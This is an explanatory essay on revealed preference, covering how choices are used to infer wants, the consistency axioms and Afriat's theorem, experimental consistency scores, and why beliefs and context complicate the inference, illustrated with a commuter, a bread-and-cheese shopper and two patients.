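# Inferring What People Want from What They Do: Revealed Preference and Its Dependence on Context

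## Inferring a want from an action

Revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from what someone chose when other options were available. The idea comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop all reference to mental states. Most economists never went that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but the habit of inferring wants from behaviour spread widely. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, finds it in welfare economics, in the design of recommender systems and in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. People also use it in everyday arguments, as in "if you really wanted to learn the piano, you'd practise."

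A woman drives to work every weekday. A bus runs from the end of her street to within a few minutes' walk of her office, and the fare is less than she pays for parking. Her neighbour sees her drive off each morning and concludes that she prefers driving.

Maybe she does like driving. But she would also drive if she thought the bus was unreliable, perhaps because it was two years ago, before the company changed the timetable. She would drive if the bus were always full by the time it reached her stop, or if she finished late and had to walk home from the stop along streets that are empty partly because everybody else drives. She might hate driving in all three of these cases, so the neighbour's one observation has at least four possible explanations.

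### Taking the case apart

Someone prefers A to B if she would rather have A than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to a particular person or group and rank one thing against another. The commuter can therefore prefer the car to the bus while disliking both.

It matters whether she is ranking the car and the bus or what they bring her. She cares about the vehicles because they get her to her desk by nine, or give her forty minutes to read, or mean she doesn't have to walk home alone. Similarly, in the encyclopedia's example, someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

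The menu is the set of options from which she chooses. If the 7:40 is full when it reaches her, catching it is not on her menu, even though it is on the timetable, and the neighbour can't tell from her driving whether she would prefer the car to a bus with a free seat. Hawkins Tech Lab makes this complaint about housing research. An analyst sees that a neighbourhood is mostly detached houses and infers that households prefer them, although households can only choose from the homes on offer.

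Her beliefs are what she thinks is true about the options, and she acts on them whether or not they are correct. If she thinks the bus is late one morning in three, she is responding to that rate when she turns it down, even if the bus is actually late one morning in fifty.

A frame is a feature of how options are presented, such as a default or an order, that may change what people choose without changing the options themselves. An employer might send every new employee a form with "parking permit" already ticked and "bus pass" below it. Moving the tick to "bus pass" would leave both options the same, but some people who now drive would take the bus instead.

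Context means everything in the situation that affects the choice, apart from the preference itself: the person's beliefs, the options, how the options are presented and what other people do. Counterfactual behaviour is what someone would do in a situation that has not occurred, such as what this woman would do if the bus had a seat for her.

### Words and deeds

The neighbour could ask her. Her answer would give him a stated preference, a ranking of options taken from what someone says. Economists have traditionally trusted stated preferences less than preferences inferred from actions. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* illustrates why with a person who talks at length about composers and concertos, but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Some happiness research based on surveys suggests that people gain little or no happiness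 from income beyond $20,000. Econlib (2005) objects that people's behaviour contradicts this, citing the maxim "watch what people do, not what they say".

The usual reason for trusting deeds is that people give something up to do them. The commuter pays for petrol and parking. She gives up nothing by telling a neighbour that she would love to take the bus, and he may think better of her for it if he worries about the climate. Agoraphilia (2005) takes this reasoning to its limit and treats speech as another action with drawbacks and benefits, so that someone who says "I want X" reveals only that she wants somebody to think she wants X. Plenty of smokers say they want to quit. They may mean it, pain and difficulty included, or they may be giving the answer people expect. Edelman explains the hold of revealed preference more practically. Choice data are simple, robust and detailed, and they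 exist for nearly everything, so any rival source of information would have to match those strengths.

What people say is still some evidence of what they want. Another post on Econlib (2005) grants that people lie and make mistakes, but calls it an over-reaction to stop listening to them. Economists who find that asking people is a good way to get new ideas, the post argues, can't plausibly hold that asking is useless for testing old ones. What people say about a choice can also agree quite well with what they do. Taylor (2012), in *Risk Aversion and Information Acquisition Across Real and Hypothetical Settings*, had subjects make real and hypothetical risky choices and found no significant difference in their average measured attitude to risk. This is mildly reassuring, but an average can hide differences that cancel out, and people have less reason to show off in a laboratory gamble than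 when asked about their taste in music.

What the commuter says may be better evidence than what she does on the point the neighbour cares about. Her driving fits all four explanations equally well, but her statement that the bus is "always full by the time it gets to me" fits one much better than the rest. She could be making an excuse, but he can check whether the bus is full by standing at the stop.

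People also act for an audience, or under pressure from one. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) considers someone who joins a riot against the government. It is trivially true that by joining he reveals he would rather riot than not. It doesn't follow that he wants a change of government, since he may have joined only because he thought it was dangerous to stay out.

### Three claims in "she really wants to drive"

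When the neighbour says that the commuter really wants to drive, he might mean that she chooses to drive, that she has some attitude towards driving that explains her choice, or that driving is what she should be given, so the town ought to build her a car park. People easily move from one of these claims to another, though the evidence for each is different.

The claim about choice is the most modest. Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference* describes the version common in economics, in which someone prefers X to Y if she is disposed to choose X when Y is available. If her dispositions meet certain formal consistency conditions, an observer can represent them with a utility function, a rule that gives a higher number to whatever she prefers. Economists of this school take that function to be her true utility function. The claim about choice is enough for a planner who only needs to know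 how many parking spaces to provide next month, because he doesn't need to know people's reasons so long as nothing changes.

Often, though, people want to know the reasons for a choice. Ridout (2023), in *Choosing for the Right Reasons*, points out that moral and legal judgements depend on them. Someone who withholds a donation out of stinginess deserves blame, but someone who withholds it because she doubts that the charity is effective may not, although the charity receives nothing in either case. An employer breaks the law by firing a worker out of personal animosity, but not by firing her because of her work. An observer who records only the choice can't tell which reason the person had.

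Philosophers dispute whether the explanation of a choice has to be psychological. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, argues that a disposition to choose can causally explain a choice, and sometimes does so better than a mental state would, for instance when different psychological mechanisms produce the same disposition in different people. If a thousand commuters drive for different reasons but nearly all of them would stop if parking cost twice as much, their shared disposition may be more useful to know than their individual reasons. Beck, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, examines the recent philosophical defences of revealed preference and concludes that none of them succeeds.

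The claim about what she should be given matters most in policy. As Conlon describes the standard approach, economists observe how people choose between alternatives, infer their preferences, and use those preferences to work out how a policy affects their welfare. This relies on a value judgment, that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and on the observer having identified the preference correctly. Suppose the town council notices that hardly anyone from the commuter's street rides the bus, decides that residents don't want it, and cuts the service. If they drive because the bus is full, the council has inferred the opposite of what they want.

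Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences* (2008) summarises a working paper by Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian, who name conditions under which revealed and true preferences may differ. One is passive choice, as when an employer enrols workers in a retirement plan by default. Another is complexity, as when someone faces a great many options or a very uncertain future. A third is lack of experience, which is why people probably get better deals on groceries than on used cars.

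One response is to reconstruct what people would have chosen without the mistakes and treat that as what they should get. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) objects that economists who do this tacitly assume that each person contains a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that this inner agent has the authority to say what is good for the whole person. This is a serious objection to correcting her errors and then inferring from "she drives" that "she should have a car park". It is a much weaker objection to merely trying to find out why she drives.

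### Conditional revealed preference

Conditional revealed preference requires a claim about what a person values to predict both what she does now and what she would do in substantially different situations, for example if she had other information or expected other people to behave differently. Her preferences are then one part of a larger model of her that also includes her beliefs and limitations. An observer who wants to infer her preferences has to get the larger model roughly right as well.

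All four explanations account for the commuter's driving this morning, but they predict different choices on other mornings. In the table below, each of the last three columns changes one thing and leaves the rest the same.

| Why she drives | Today | She learns the bus is punctual | The bus has a free seat | The evening streets are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes driving | car | car | car | car |
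| She thinks the bus is unreliable | car | bus | car | car |
| The bus is full | car | car | bus | car |
| She avoids empty streets | car | car | car | bus |

A neighbour who says "she prefers driving" has said very little if he means only the column headed "Today", but if he means the whole top row, his claim could turn out to be false.

Real people can have two reasons at once, which the table leaves out. Suppose that, all else equal, she would pay £3 a day to sit on the bus with a book instead of driving. She would also pay £4 to avoid wondering when she'll arrive, and another £4 to avoid the walk home in the dark. The bus is then £5 worse for her than the car. If she learns that the bus is punctual, one £4 penalty disappears, but the bus is still £1 worse, so she keeps driving. The neighbour, who told her about the new timetable, may well decide that she likes driving after all. He would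 be wrong, because if the streets also became busy, the bus would be £3 better than the car and she would take it.

The same caution applies to a case that Oliboni uses in arguing that philosophers and economists both underrate revealed preference as a starting point for judging what is good for people. A development economist runs a campaign to teach poor consumers about the dangers of lead in paint. Tests show that they have fully mastered the facts, but they keep buying leaded paint, which disappoints the economist. This is a useful experiment by the standard of conditional revealed preference, because the economist changes what consumers know and then observes what they buy. The result counts against the idea that they chose leaded paint out of ignorance, but it doesn't yet distinguish buyers who would rather save the money from buyers whose shop stocks nothing else.

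Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, held that actual choice demonstrates a person's preferences, but he did not accept the demand. As Megger explains, he rejected Samuelson's version because he thought it tacitly assumed that preferences stay constant over time. An observer who follows Rothbard strictly can infer a ranking only for the moment of choice and can't assume that it still holds the next morning. The observer avoids many errors this way, but can't tell the council what would happen if it bought a second bus.

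Rothbard's worry about constancy is fair, because tastes do change with circumstances. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or who wants an orange only because she has eaten apples for days. Her want itself varies, whereas the commuter's behaviour can change with her situation while her want stays fixed. An observer has to allow for both possibilities. Conditional revealed preference also differs from idealised preference, which is what someone would prefer if fully informed and reasoning well, because the situations it considers include ordinary ones in which the person knows a little more than she does today and is still busy, tired and fallible.

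### The inference as a chain

To infer her preferences properly, the neighbour starts with her choice to drive. He then needs to know what her options were, including whether she could have boarded the bus at all, and what she believed about them, such as how late she thinks the bus runs. He also needs to know how the options were presented to her, including the form with the box already ticked. He has to consider what other people were doing and what she expected them to do, because their driving empties the streets she would have to walk along. Only then can he propose a ranking, for example that she would rather read on a punctual bus than drive, and would rather drive than walk home alone. Finally, he tests the ranking in a new situation. If the council adds a second bus at 7:50, he predicts whether she will take it before she chooses, and someone checks the prediction against what she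 does.

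## From observed choices to a ranking

Economists have a formal version of the neighbour's inference, which they usually apply to shopping because an observer can record prices and the quantities someone bought. The method goes back to Samuelson's 1938 article. At the time, economists assumed that the more bread people have, the less cheese they will give up for another loaf. Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe this, other than that it led to plausible-looking demand, and he complained that even the most modern work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted to rebuild the theory on a few postulates, and Wong quotes him later that year saying there were three. Historians dispute whether he meant to get rid of utility altogether. *Not a behaviorist* argues that from about the middle of 1938 he was already defending utility as a record of how someone ranks things.

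### The weak axiom

A shopper buys only bread and cheese. On her first trip, a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, and she spends £10 on bundle A, six loaves and two cheeses. Bundle B, two loaves and three cheeses, would have cost her £8. She could afford B but bought A, so economists say that A is directly revealed preferred to B. In general, if she buys a bundle x at prices p, x is directly revealed preferred to every bundle y that costs no more at those prices (p·y ≤ p·x).

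Samuelson's weak axiom requires that if she chooses A when she can afford B, she never chooses B when she can afford A. Whether she breaks it depends on the prices as well as on what she buys. She buys B in both of the possible second trips below.

| Trip | Loaf | Cheese | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £1 | £2 | £10 | £8 | A |
| Second, version one | £2 | £1 | £14 | £7 | B |
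| Second, version two | £1 | £4 | £14 | £14 | B |

In version one, her choices are consistent: she spends £7 and A costs £14, so she can't afford A. In version two, A and B both cost £14. She bought A on the first trip when she could have bought B, then bought B when she could have bought A, so her choices violate the axiom. An observer who saw what she bought but not the prices couldn't tell the two versions apart.

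### Longer chains

Comparing bundles two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a student has £2 a day for lunch. On Monday soup costs £2, salad £1 and a sandwich £3, and he buys soup. On Tuesday salad costs £2, a sandwich £1 and soup £3, and he buys salad. On Wednesday a sandwich costs £2, soup £1 and salad £3, and he buys a sandwich.

No two of these days conflict. When he bought salad, for example, he couldn't afford soup. But together his choices rank soup above salad, salad above a sandwich and a sandwich above soup. Someone with these preferences would pay a few pence for each swap and end up with the lunch he started with. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such loops with the strong axiom. With only two goods, as Blundell (2017) notes in *Consumer Behaviour and Revealed Preference*, it adds nothing to the weak axiom.

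The strong axiom is a little too strong, because it treats indifference as a contradiction. Someone who likes two bundles equally might buy either one when they cost the same. The generalised axiom (GARP) allows for this. A loop violates it only if, at some step, the bundle the shopper passed up was strictly cheaper than the one she bought. Version two of the shopping trip still fails, because B was £2 cheaper than A on the first trip. She could have bought B and some extra bread, so indifference between A and B can't explain why she chose A.

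### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows a consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every price and income. Nobody has data like that. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 what an observer can do with a finite list of purchases, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, give a full statement of his theorem. For any finite list of prices and purchases, these three conditions are equivalent:

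1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. Some utility function fits them, so that each purchase was at least as good as everything else she could have bought for the money. The function must be non-satiated, meaning that a small change to any bundle could always make it better.
3. For each purchase t there is a utility number Uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

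The number λₜ is the utility of an extra pound on trip t. The inequality therefore means that another bundle's utility can exceed that of the one she bought by at most λₜ times the extra money it would have cost.

In version one, B would have cost £2 less than A on the first trip, and A would have cost £7 more than B on the second. The inequalities are U(B) ≤ U(A) − 2λ₁ and U(A) ≤ U(B) + 7λ₂. Setting both λs to 1, U(A) to 2 and U(B) to 0 satisfies them. From these numbers, an observer can build a utility function that scores a bundle of b loaves and c cheeses as the smaller of b + 2c − 8 and 2b + c − 7. A scores 2, the highest score she could get for £10 on the first trip, and B scores 0, the highest she could get for £7 on the second.

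In version two, the second inequality becomes U(A) ≤ U(B) because the two bundles cost the same. The first is still U(B) < U(A), so no values of U(A) and U(B) can satisfy both.

The theorem does not guarantee a unique utility function. U(A) could also be 5, and each such choice of numbers gives another function that fits her two purchases perfectly. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, say that many kinds of preference usually fit the same data, so an observer can hope to recover only a set of rankings, not a single one. They add that if any non-satiated utility function fits, then a continuous, increasing and concave one fits too. Concavity is the modern form of the assumption about bread and cheese that bothered Samuelson, and no list of purchases at fixed prices per item can refute it.

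### When the axiom fails

Suppose version two happened. The shopper may have misread the price of cheese or lost her taste for bread. She may also have had four loaves in the freezer from her first trip, or a guest who eats a lot of Cheddar. These explanations predict different things for her third trip, since she probably won't misread the price again and the guest will leave, but they all fit the two purchases equally well. The observer can call the second purchase a mistake only if he already believes that her tastes and her circumstances at home stayed the same.

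*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar list of reasons for GARP violations. People miscalculate or click in the wrong place, and they fall back on simple rules when a problem is hard. They may also be maximising a utility function that depends on a factor the observer hasn't recorded. Their choices then satisfy GARP if that factor stays fixed, but can violate it if the factor varies between choices, even though they made no mistake. Time is one possible factor, for which the paper cites work by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel.

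One standard criticism of the method that Blundell lists is that a failed test doesn't help anyone describe the irrationality or work out in which direction tastes have changed. He thinks newer techniques have answered this criticism. They may well have when the observer has a lot of data and assumes that people choose rationally, because the observer can then treat every failure as a change in taste. Someone who doubts that assumption still has the same three possible explanations for a failure.

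### Scoring people for consistency

Choi, Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman ran the best-known large test, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014. They recruited 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel, who each made 25 choices on a computer. Each round showed a line of possible ways to divide points between two accounts, and the slope of the line set the price of a point in one account in terms of the other. At the end, the computer picked one round at random, then one of the two accounts with equal chances, and paid the person €0.25 for each point in it. Dividing the points equally guaranteed the same payment whichever account was picked, while putting more in the cheaper account raised both the average payment and the risk.

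GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so the experimenters used Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index to measure how badly someone fails. The index is the largest fraction e at which the person's choices no longer contradict each other when every budget is multiplied by e. Shrinking the budgets can remove contradictions because fewer bundles then count as ones the person passed up.

Suppose cheese had cost £5 on the shopper's second trip and she had bought B. She would have paid £17 when A cost £16. With slightly less than 16/17 of her money, she could not have afforded A, so her score is 16/17, or about 0.94. Because of the tie in version two, taking even a penny off her budget would make A unaffordable, so her score is arbitrarily close to 1 even though she fails the axiom.

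The Dutch subjects scored 0.881 on average, meaning that removing the contradictions would require cutting their budgets by about 12 percent. In an earlier experiment at Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954 over 50 rounds, which is a stricter test. Among the Dutch, low-income subjects scored 3.3 percentage points below high-income ones, and older subjects 5.1 points below younger ones. When the person who handled a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, this was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics.

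Choi and colleagues interpret low scores as a sign of poor decision-making. That interpretation is easier to accept here than in a supermarket, because the subjects could not stockpile and their tastes had little time to change between rounds. High scores are harder to interpret. Someone who puts every point into the first account in every round gets a perfect 1, even though that account is often the expensive one and both are equally likely to pay. To detect such behavior, the experimenters added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and scored the combined set, which lowered the average to 0.733. They also warn that people may look consistent because they follow a simple rule to handle a complicated task, in which case the ranking an observer infers from their choices may not be the one they hold.

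*Testing consumer theory* (Adena, Huck and Rasul 2017) took the test outside the laboratory, using a 2006 mailing in which the Bavarian State Opera asked people to donate to a youth project. Recipients got different offers from an anonymous lead donor, such as 50 cents added to each euro given or a flat €20 added to any gift. These two offers add the same amount to a gift of €40, and the 50-cent offer adds more to larger gifts. If people choose consistently, the share giving at least €40 should therefore be no lower among those who got the 50-cent offer. Thirteen of fourteen such comparisons came out as consistent choice would predict, and the choices of at least 80 percent of the donors fitted GARP. Each person received only one letter, so no individual had the chance to choose inconsistently, and the evidence comes entirely from comparing randomly chosen groups.

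*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares people's consistency scores on experimental tasks about risk, food and sharing with scores from their supermarket purchases. The supermarket scores are harder to interpret because each customer faced a different set of budgets, and some sets make it much harder to fail the consistency test than others.

### Tests that are hard to fail

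Suppose the shopper has £10 one week, when bread costs £1 and cheese £2. The next week she has £12, bread still costs £1, and cheese costs £2.10. Any bundle that uses up the £12 would have cost more than £11.40 the week before, when she had only £10, so she can't be buying something she previously turned down. Her choices would therefore pass the consistency test even if she made them at random.

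In ordinary spending data, budget lines often don't cross, because relative prices change little while people's budgets change more. Adena and colleagues give this as a reason why tests on consumer panels tend to be weak. A pass is informative only if the budget lines cross, so that each includes some bundles the shopper could also have afforded on the other occasion.

Even then, most choices pass. Reinhard Selten measured how demanding such a test is by the fraction of all the ways someone could spend her money that would satisfy the axiom. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two crossing budgets in which the fraction is 40/49, or about 82 percent. The fraction is the same for a shopper with £12 to spend each week if bread costs £3 and cheese £4 one week, and the prices are swapped the next. She fails only if,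 in each week, she buys less than 12/7 units of whichever food is cheaper. If she picks a point at random along each budget line, the chance of that is 3/7 each week, so she fails 9 times in 49.

Adding goods makes the test easier to pass. When Crawford and Tian add a third good to their example, the fraction of random choices that pass rises to about 95 percent. They prove that, if relative prices keep varying, this fraction approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Shoppers contradict themselves only if they concentrate their spending on goods that were cheaper on another occasion. With many goods, there are far more ways to spread money fairly evenly than to concentrate it like this, so random choices rarely produce a contradiction. In simulations with prices about as dispersed as in American grocery records, eleven goods were enough for random choices to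 pass 95 percent of the time over ten shopping trips. Over fifty trips, it took twenty goods.

In the same simulations, reducing the spread of prices made the test stricter, because the budget lines lay close together and crossed more often. With 25 trips and the usual spread, random choices passed 90 percent of the time once there were 14 goods, but with half the spread, reaching that pass rate took 42 goods. Small price changes weaken the test when they come with larger changes in people's budgets, as with the extra £2 above.

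An observer can make the test harder to pass by adding assumptions. A common one is separability, which means that how someone trades off two goods in a group, such as two cheeses, doesn't depend on what she buys outside the group. With 24 goods and ten trips, random choices satisfy GARP 99.96 percent of the time. If the observer also requires separability across six groups of four goods, at most about 7 percent pass. But a rational person can also fail this stricter test, for example because her taste for cheese depends on whether she has bought wine.

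### Prices she has not faced

Afriat's theorem concerns purchases someone has already made. To predict the next one, an observer assumes that the same ranking will apply and works out which choices would be consistent with the earlier purchases.

In version one, the shopper bought A and later B without contradicting herself. Now she has £14, bread costs £1, cheese costs £4, and the shop sells both in any quantity. If she spends the whole £14 and buys more than two cheeses, her bundle would have cost less than £10 on her first trip. She chose A over that bundle then, and she can afford A now, so buying the bundle would break the axiom. The observer can therefore predict that she will buy at most two cheeses and at least six loaves. In particular, she won't buy B, the choice that broke the axiom in version two.

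This leaves anything from no cheese to two, but another purchase can narrow the range. Suppose that on a third trip, with bread at £1 and cheese at £5, she spent £15 on ten loaves and one cheese. That bundle costs exactly £14 at the new prices, so she can afford it again. Any way of spending £14 that includes less than one cheese would have cost under £15 on the third trip, when she turned it down. The prediction is now between one and two cheeses, and between six and ten loaves.

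Blundell describes the general method. An observer takes each bundle that would use up the new budget, adds it to the list of purchases as if the consumer had bought it, and keeps it if the whole list still satisfies GARP. If the earlier purchases already violate GARP, no bundle qualifies and the method makes no prediction. More observations narrow the range of possible bundles, and unlimited data would narrow it to her actual demand. Crawford and De Rock use the same reasoning to put inner and outer limits on her indifference curves, which join bundles she likes equally well. These limits can be far apart when only one purchase has been observed.

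Real budgets are rarely so conveniently placed. Blundell therefore uses Engel curves, which show how purchases change as total spending rises while prices stay the same. For each past set of prices, he takes the bundle on the curve that would cost exactly the new budget at the new prices, because that bundle narrows the range most. He has applied this method to spending diaries from British families. The narrower range depends on a further assumption, since the diaries don't show what one family would buy at every income and every set of prices. In the version for two goods, he assumes families keep their rank, so a family that spends more on food than 60 percent of families with the same budget would also do so at other prices. This seems reasonable if food prices rise generally, but less so if only meat prices rise and some families are vegetarian.

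An observer can also predict choices that have nothing to do with prices, provided he makes some assumption about the form of the ranking. Caradonna and Chambers (2025), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, study assumptions under which a ranking stays the same when both options change in the same way. Their first example concerns a consumer who can get a bottle of wine or a pair of argyle socks, delivered on various days. An observer sees the following choices:

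- wine today over socks today
- socks tomorrow over wine in two days
- socks in two days over wine tomorrow

There is no loop here, so some ranking fits. Suppose the observer also assumes that delaying both rewards by the same number of days never changes which one she prefers. Her first choice then implies that she prefers wine to socks whether both come tomorrow or both come in two days. Together with her other choices, this means she prefers wine tomorrow to socks tomorrow, socks tomorrow to wine in two days, wine in two days to socks in two days, and socks in two days to wine tomorrow. These preferences form a loop, so no ranking that satisfies the assumption can fit her choices.

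Caradonna and Chambers call the added comparisons knock-on effects. They prove that, for assumptions where the order of the changes makes no difference (as in delaying a delivery by one day and then by three), the observed choices fit some suitable ranking exactly when the choices and all their knock-on effects together contain no loop. For other assumptions, they give a more complicated condition, which they admit may be hard to check in practice. They also characterise every prediction that follows from a given set of choices and assumptions, whichever fitting ranking is the true one.

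This is much more general, but the extra predictions are only as good as the assumptions they come from. Suppose the observer of the bread shopper assumes that doubling both bundles never changes her ranking. Because she preferred A to B, he can predict that she would take twelve loaves and four cheeses over four loaves and six cheeses, although he has never seen her with that much to spend. If bread goes stale before she can finish twelve loaves, he'll be wrong even if her tastes haven't changed.

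### What has to stay the same

Every step from her receipts to a prediction takes for granted that prices and budgets are the only parts of her situation that change. This amounts to several separate assumptions:

- The observer knows what she could afford. He usually sees what she bought and what it cost, but not how much money she had, and so, as Caradonna and Chambers explain, he assumes that she spent all of it. In version one he took A to be out of reach because she spent £7. If she had £14 in her purse, A was within reach after all.
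- Her tastes stay the same from one purchase to the next. Some economists now treat this as something to test. *It's complicated* (2026), for example, develops a test of whether people have the same preferences in a couple as they had when single.
- Nothing relevant changes at home. The bread in the freezer and the guest belong here, and so do durable goods, because someone who has just bought a bread machine will buy fewer loaves at any price.
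- She believes the same things about the goods on each occasion, and they really are the same goods. If she reads between trips that the bakery has mice, she is no longer choosing between the same options as far as she is concerned.
- The way the shop presents the goods makes no difference to her choice, so the cheese can move from the back of the shop to the till without affecting what she buys.
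- What other people do makes no difference either. This fails if she is shopping for a shared lunch and brings cheese because everyone else is bringing bread.
- One person is doing the choosing. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that tests frequently reject models that treat a household as a single consumer, which is why economists now often model the members separately. If a couple take turns to do the shopping, each can be perfectly consistent while their joint receipts break the weak axiom every other week.

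## What the chooser believed

The observer of the bread shopper assumed that the shopper knew what she was buying. Sam, however, eats a full spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what she does the next time someone offers her some. Beck, who takes the case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, uses it to illustrate what he calls the argument from belief, which Daniel Hausman and others have made against treating preferences as patterns of choice. If a preference were just a choice, anyone who knew what Sam chose would know what she preferred, but they also need to know what she thought was on the spoon.

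Beliefs can also change a choice while the preference stays the same. A vegetarian orders the falafel because she believes it contains no meat. If the waiter told her it contained meat, she would order something else, but she would still prefer food without meat.

A defender of the choice view can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances, so that preferring falafel to a kebab means choosing the falafel when one believes it is vegetarian. Beck cites Francesco Guala's answer that this brings back the psychological concepts the choice view was meant to remove. In Thoma's more careful version, an observer describes the options in line with the chooser's beliefs and includes a feature whenever believing in it would change her choice. Beck objects that the obvious reason a feature would change her choice is that she cares about it, so the observer is still using information about her motives.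 Both sides accept that the observer can't work from the choice alone.

### Being fairly sure

The obvious fix is to describe the options as the chooser sees them, so that Sam chose avocado cream. This can be hard, because an observer may not know how the chooser sees them. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates, A on top of B, and picks A. An observer infers that the chooser prefers candidate A, but the chooser never read the files and likes to take whatever is on top.

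Schwarz gives a harder case. Someone knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which. If an observer describes her options as "take the water" and "take the petrol", the description fits her belief about what is on the table, but she takes the petrol because she thinks it is the water.

Schwarz also points out that people are often unsure about their options. He describes someone who prefers apples to bananas but passes up the apple because she believes it is wax. Suppose instead that she only suspects it is wax, and that a real apple is worth 10 to her, a banana 6 and a wax apple nothing. She should take the apple if she is more than 60 percent sure that it's real. If the embarrassment of biting into wax in front of her host makes a wax apple worth −10, she needs to be more than 80 percent sure. At 70 percent, she takes the apple in the first case and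 the banana in the second, although her confidence and her liking for apples are the same.

The observer needs to know how confident she is that the apple is real, and how much she would mind each possible outcome. He won't find a false belief to correct, because the apple may well be real and being 70 percent sure of that is not a mistake.

Decision theorists describe an option by what it would bring about in each possible state of the world. Taking what looks like an apple gets the chooser an apple in one state and a lump of wax in another. Schwarz notes that the observer has to start from a description like "taking the thing that looks like an apple", because "taking an apple" rules out the wax.

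### Two patients who say no

A doctor offers two patients a treatment. Its price, side effects and time off work add up to a loss of 10, measured in the same units as the benefit. The first patient thinks the treatment has a 10 percent chance of working, but success would be worth 80 to her. The second thinks it has an 80 percent chance of working, and success would be worth 10 to him. Each expects a benefit of 8, which is less than the loss, so both decline.

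Changing the price, as economists do with bread and cheese, wouldn't help the doctor tell the two patients apart, because both accept at any cost below 8 and refuse at any cost above it. But if he tells them that the chance is actually 50 percent, and they believe him, their choices will differ.

| | Chance she believed | Value of success | Expected benefit | Expected benefit at 50% | New choice |
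|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 10% | 80 | 8 | 40 | accepts |
| Second patient | 80% | 10 | 8 | 5 | declines |

The same announcement is good news for the first patient and bad news for the second. The first patient refused out of pessimism, since she would accept the treatment at any chance of success above 12.5 percent. The second would gain nothing overall even if the treatment were certain to work. "She doesn't want it" fairly describes the second patient, but it stops being true of the first once she hears the figures.

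### Why bets don't settle it

The doctor might try to find out what the patients believe by offering them bets. If the first patient is indifferent between winning £100 if the treatment works and winning £100 if a ten-sided die lands on 1, he can infer that she gives the treatment a 10 percent chance of working. This method assumes that £100 is worth the same to her whether or not the treatment works.

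That assumption can easily fail. Suppose another patient has recovered from an illness that might come back. She is indifferent between receiving £100 if the illness returns and receiving £100 if it doesn't, so the doctor infers that she puts the chance of a relapse at 1/2. But perhaps she puts it at 1/4 and would value money three times as much if she were ill, because she would have to pay for care.

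The general result needs only a line of algebra. Let u₁ be the utility of an option's outcome if she relapses, and u₂ its utility if she stays well. With probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, the option's expected utility is u₁/2 + u₂/2. Now change the probabilities to 1/4 and 3/4, and the utilities to 2u₁ and 2u₂/3. The expected utility is

¼ × 2u₁ + ¾ × ⅔u₂ = u₁/2 + u₂/2,

exactly as before. This holds for every option, so the two descriptions rank all options in the same way. In the table below, a pound is worth 1 in both states under the first description. Under the second, it is worth 2 if she is ill and 2/3 if she is well.

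| Bet | Chances 1/2 and 1/2 | Chances 1/4 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| £100 if she relapses | 50 | 50 |
| £100 if she stays well | 50 | 50 |
| £60 either way | 60 | 60 |

Her choices depend only on probability multiplied by utility in each state, so an observer can replace these probabilities with any others above zero and adjust the utilities to fit the same choices. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the classic account of how to derive probabilities from choices, yields a single set of probabilities by assuming that each prize is worth the same in every state, which her bets can't confirm or refute.

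Beliefs are as hard to infer from choices as wants are, because a choice depends on both. Someone who buys a lot of health insurance may expect to fall ill, or she may think illness unlikely but know that she would be desperate for money if it happened. To infer what she believes, an observer has to assume something about what she wants, and vice versa.

The doctor may be unable to tell which description is right even after the patient gets new evidence. Suppose her scan result is three times as likely in people who go on to relapse as in those who stay well. If she started at 1/2, she now puts the chance of a relapse at 3/4, and if she started at 1/4, she now puts it at 1/2. In both cases she now values the bet on a relapse three times as much as the bet on staying well. The doctor could tell the descriptions apart if he got her to believe a definite figure, such as 50 percent. She would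 then remain indifferent under the first description but prefer the bet on a relapse under the second. Giving people information therefore works best when the observer also knows what they believe afterwards.

### Asking people what they expect

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists should collect people's subjective probabilities instead of assuming, as they usually do, that people know the true ones (rational expectations). He finds this assumption implausible for something like the effect of schooling on pay, because a teenager trying to work it out faces the same problem as labour economists, who disagree about the answer.

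Assumptions about what people expect can change the conclusion about what they want. A 1971 study that Manski describes assumed that students expect to earn the average income of earlier students who chose the same subject, whatever their own ability. Another, from 1979, assumed that students take their ability into account and forecast their income correctly. A researcher who assumes that students consider their ability, when they actually ignore it, may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all.

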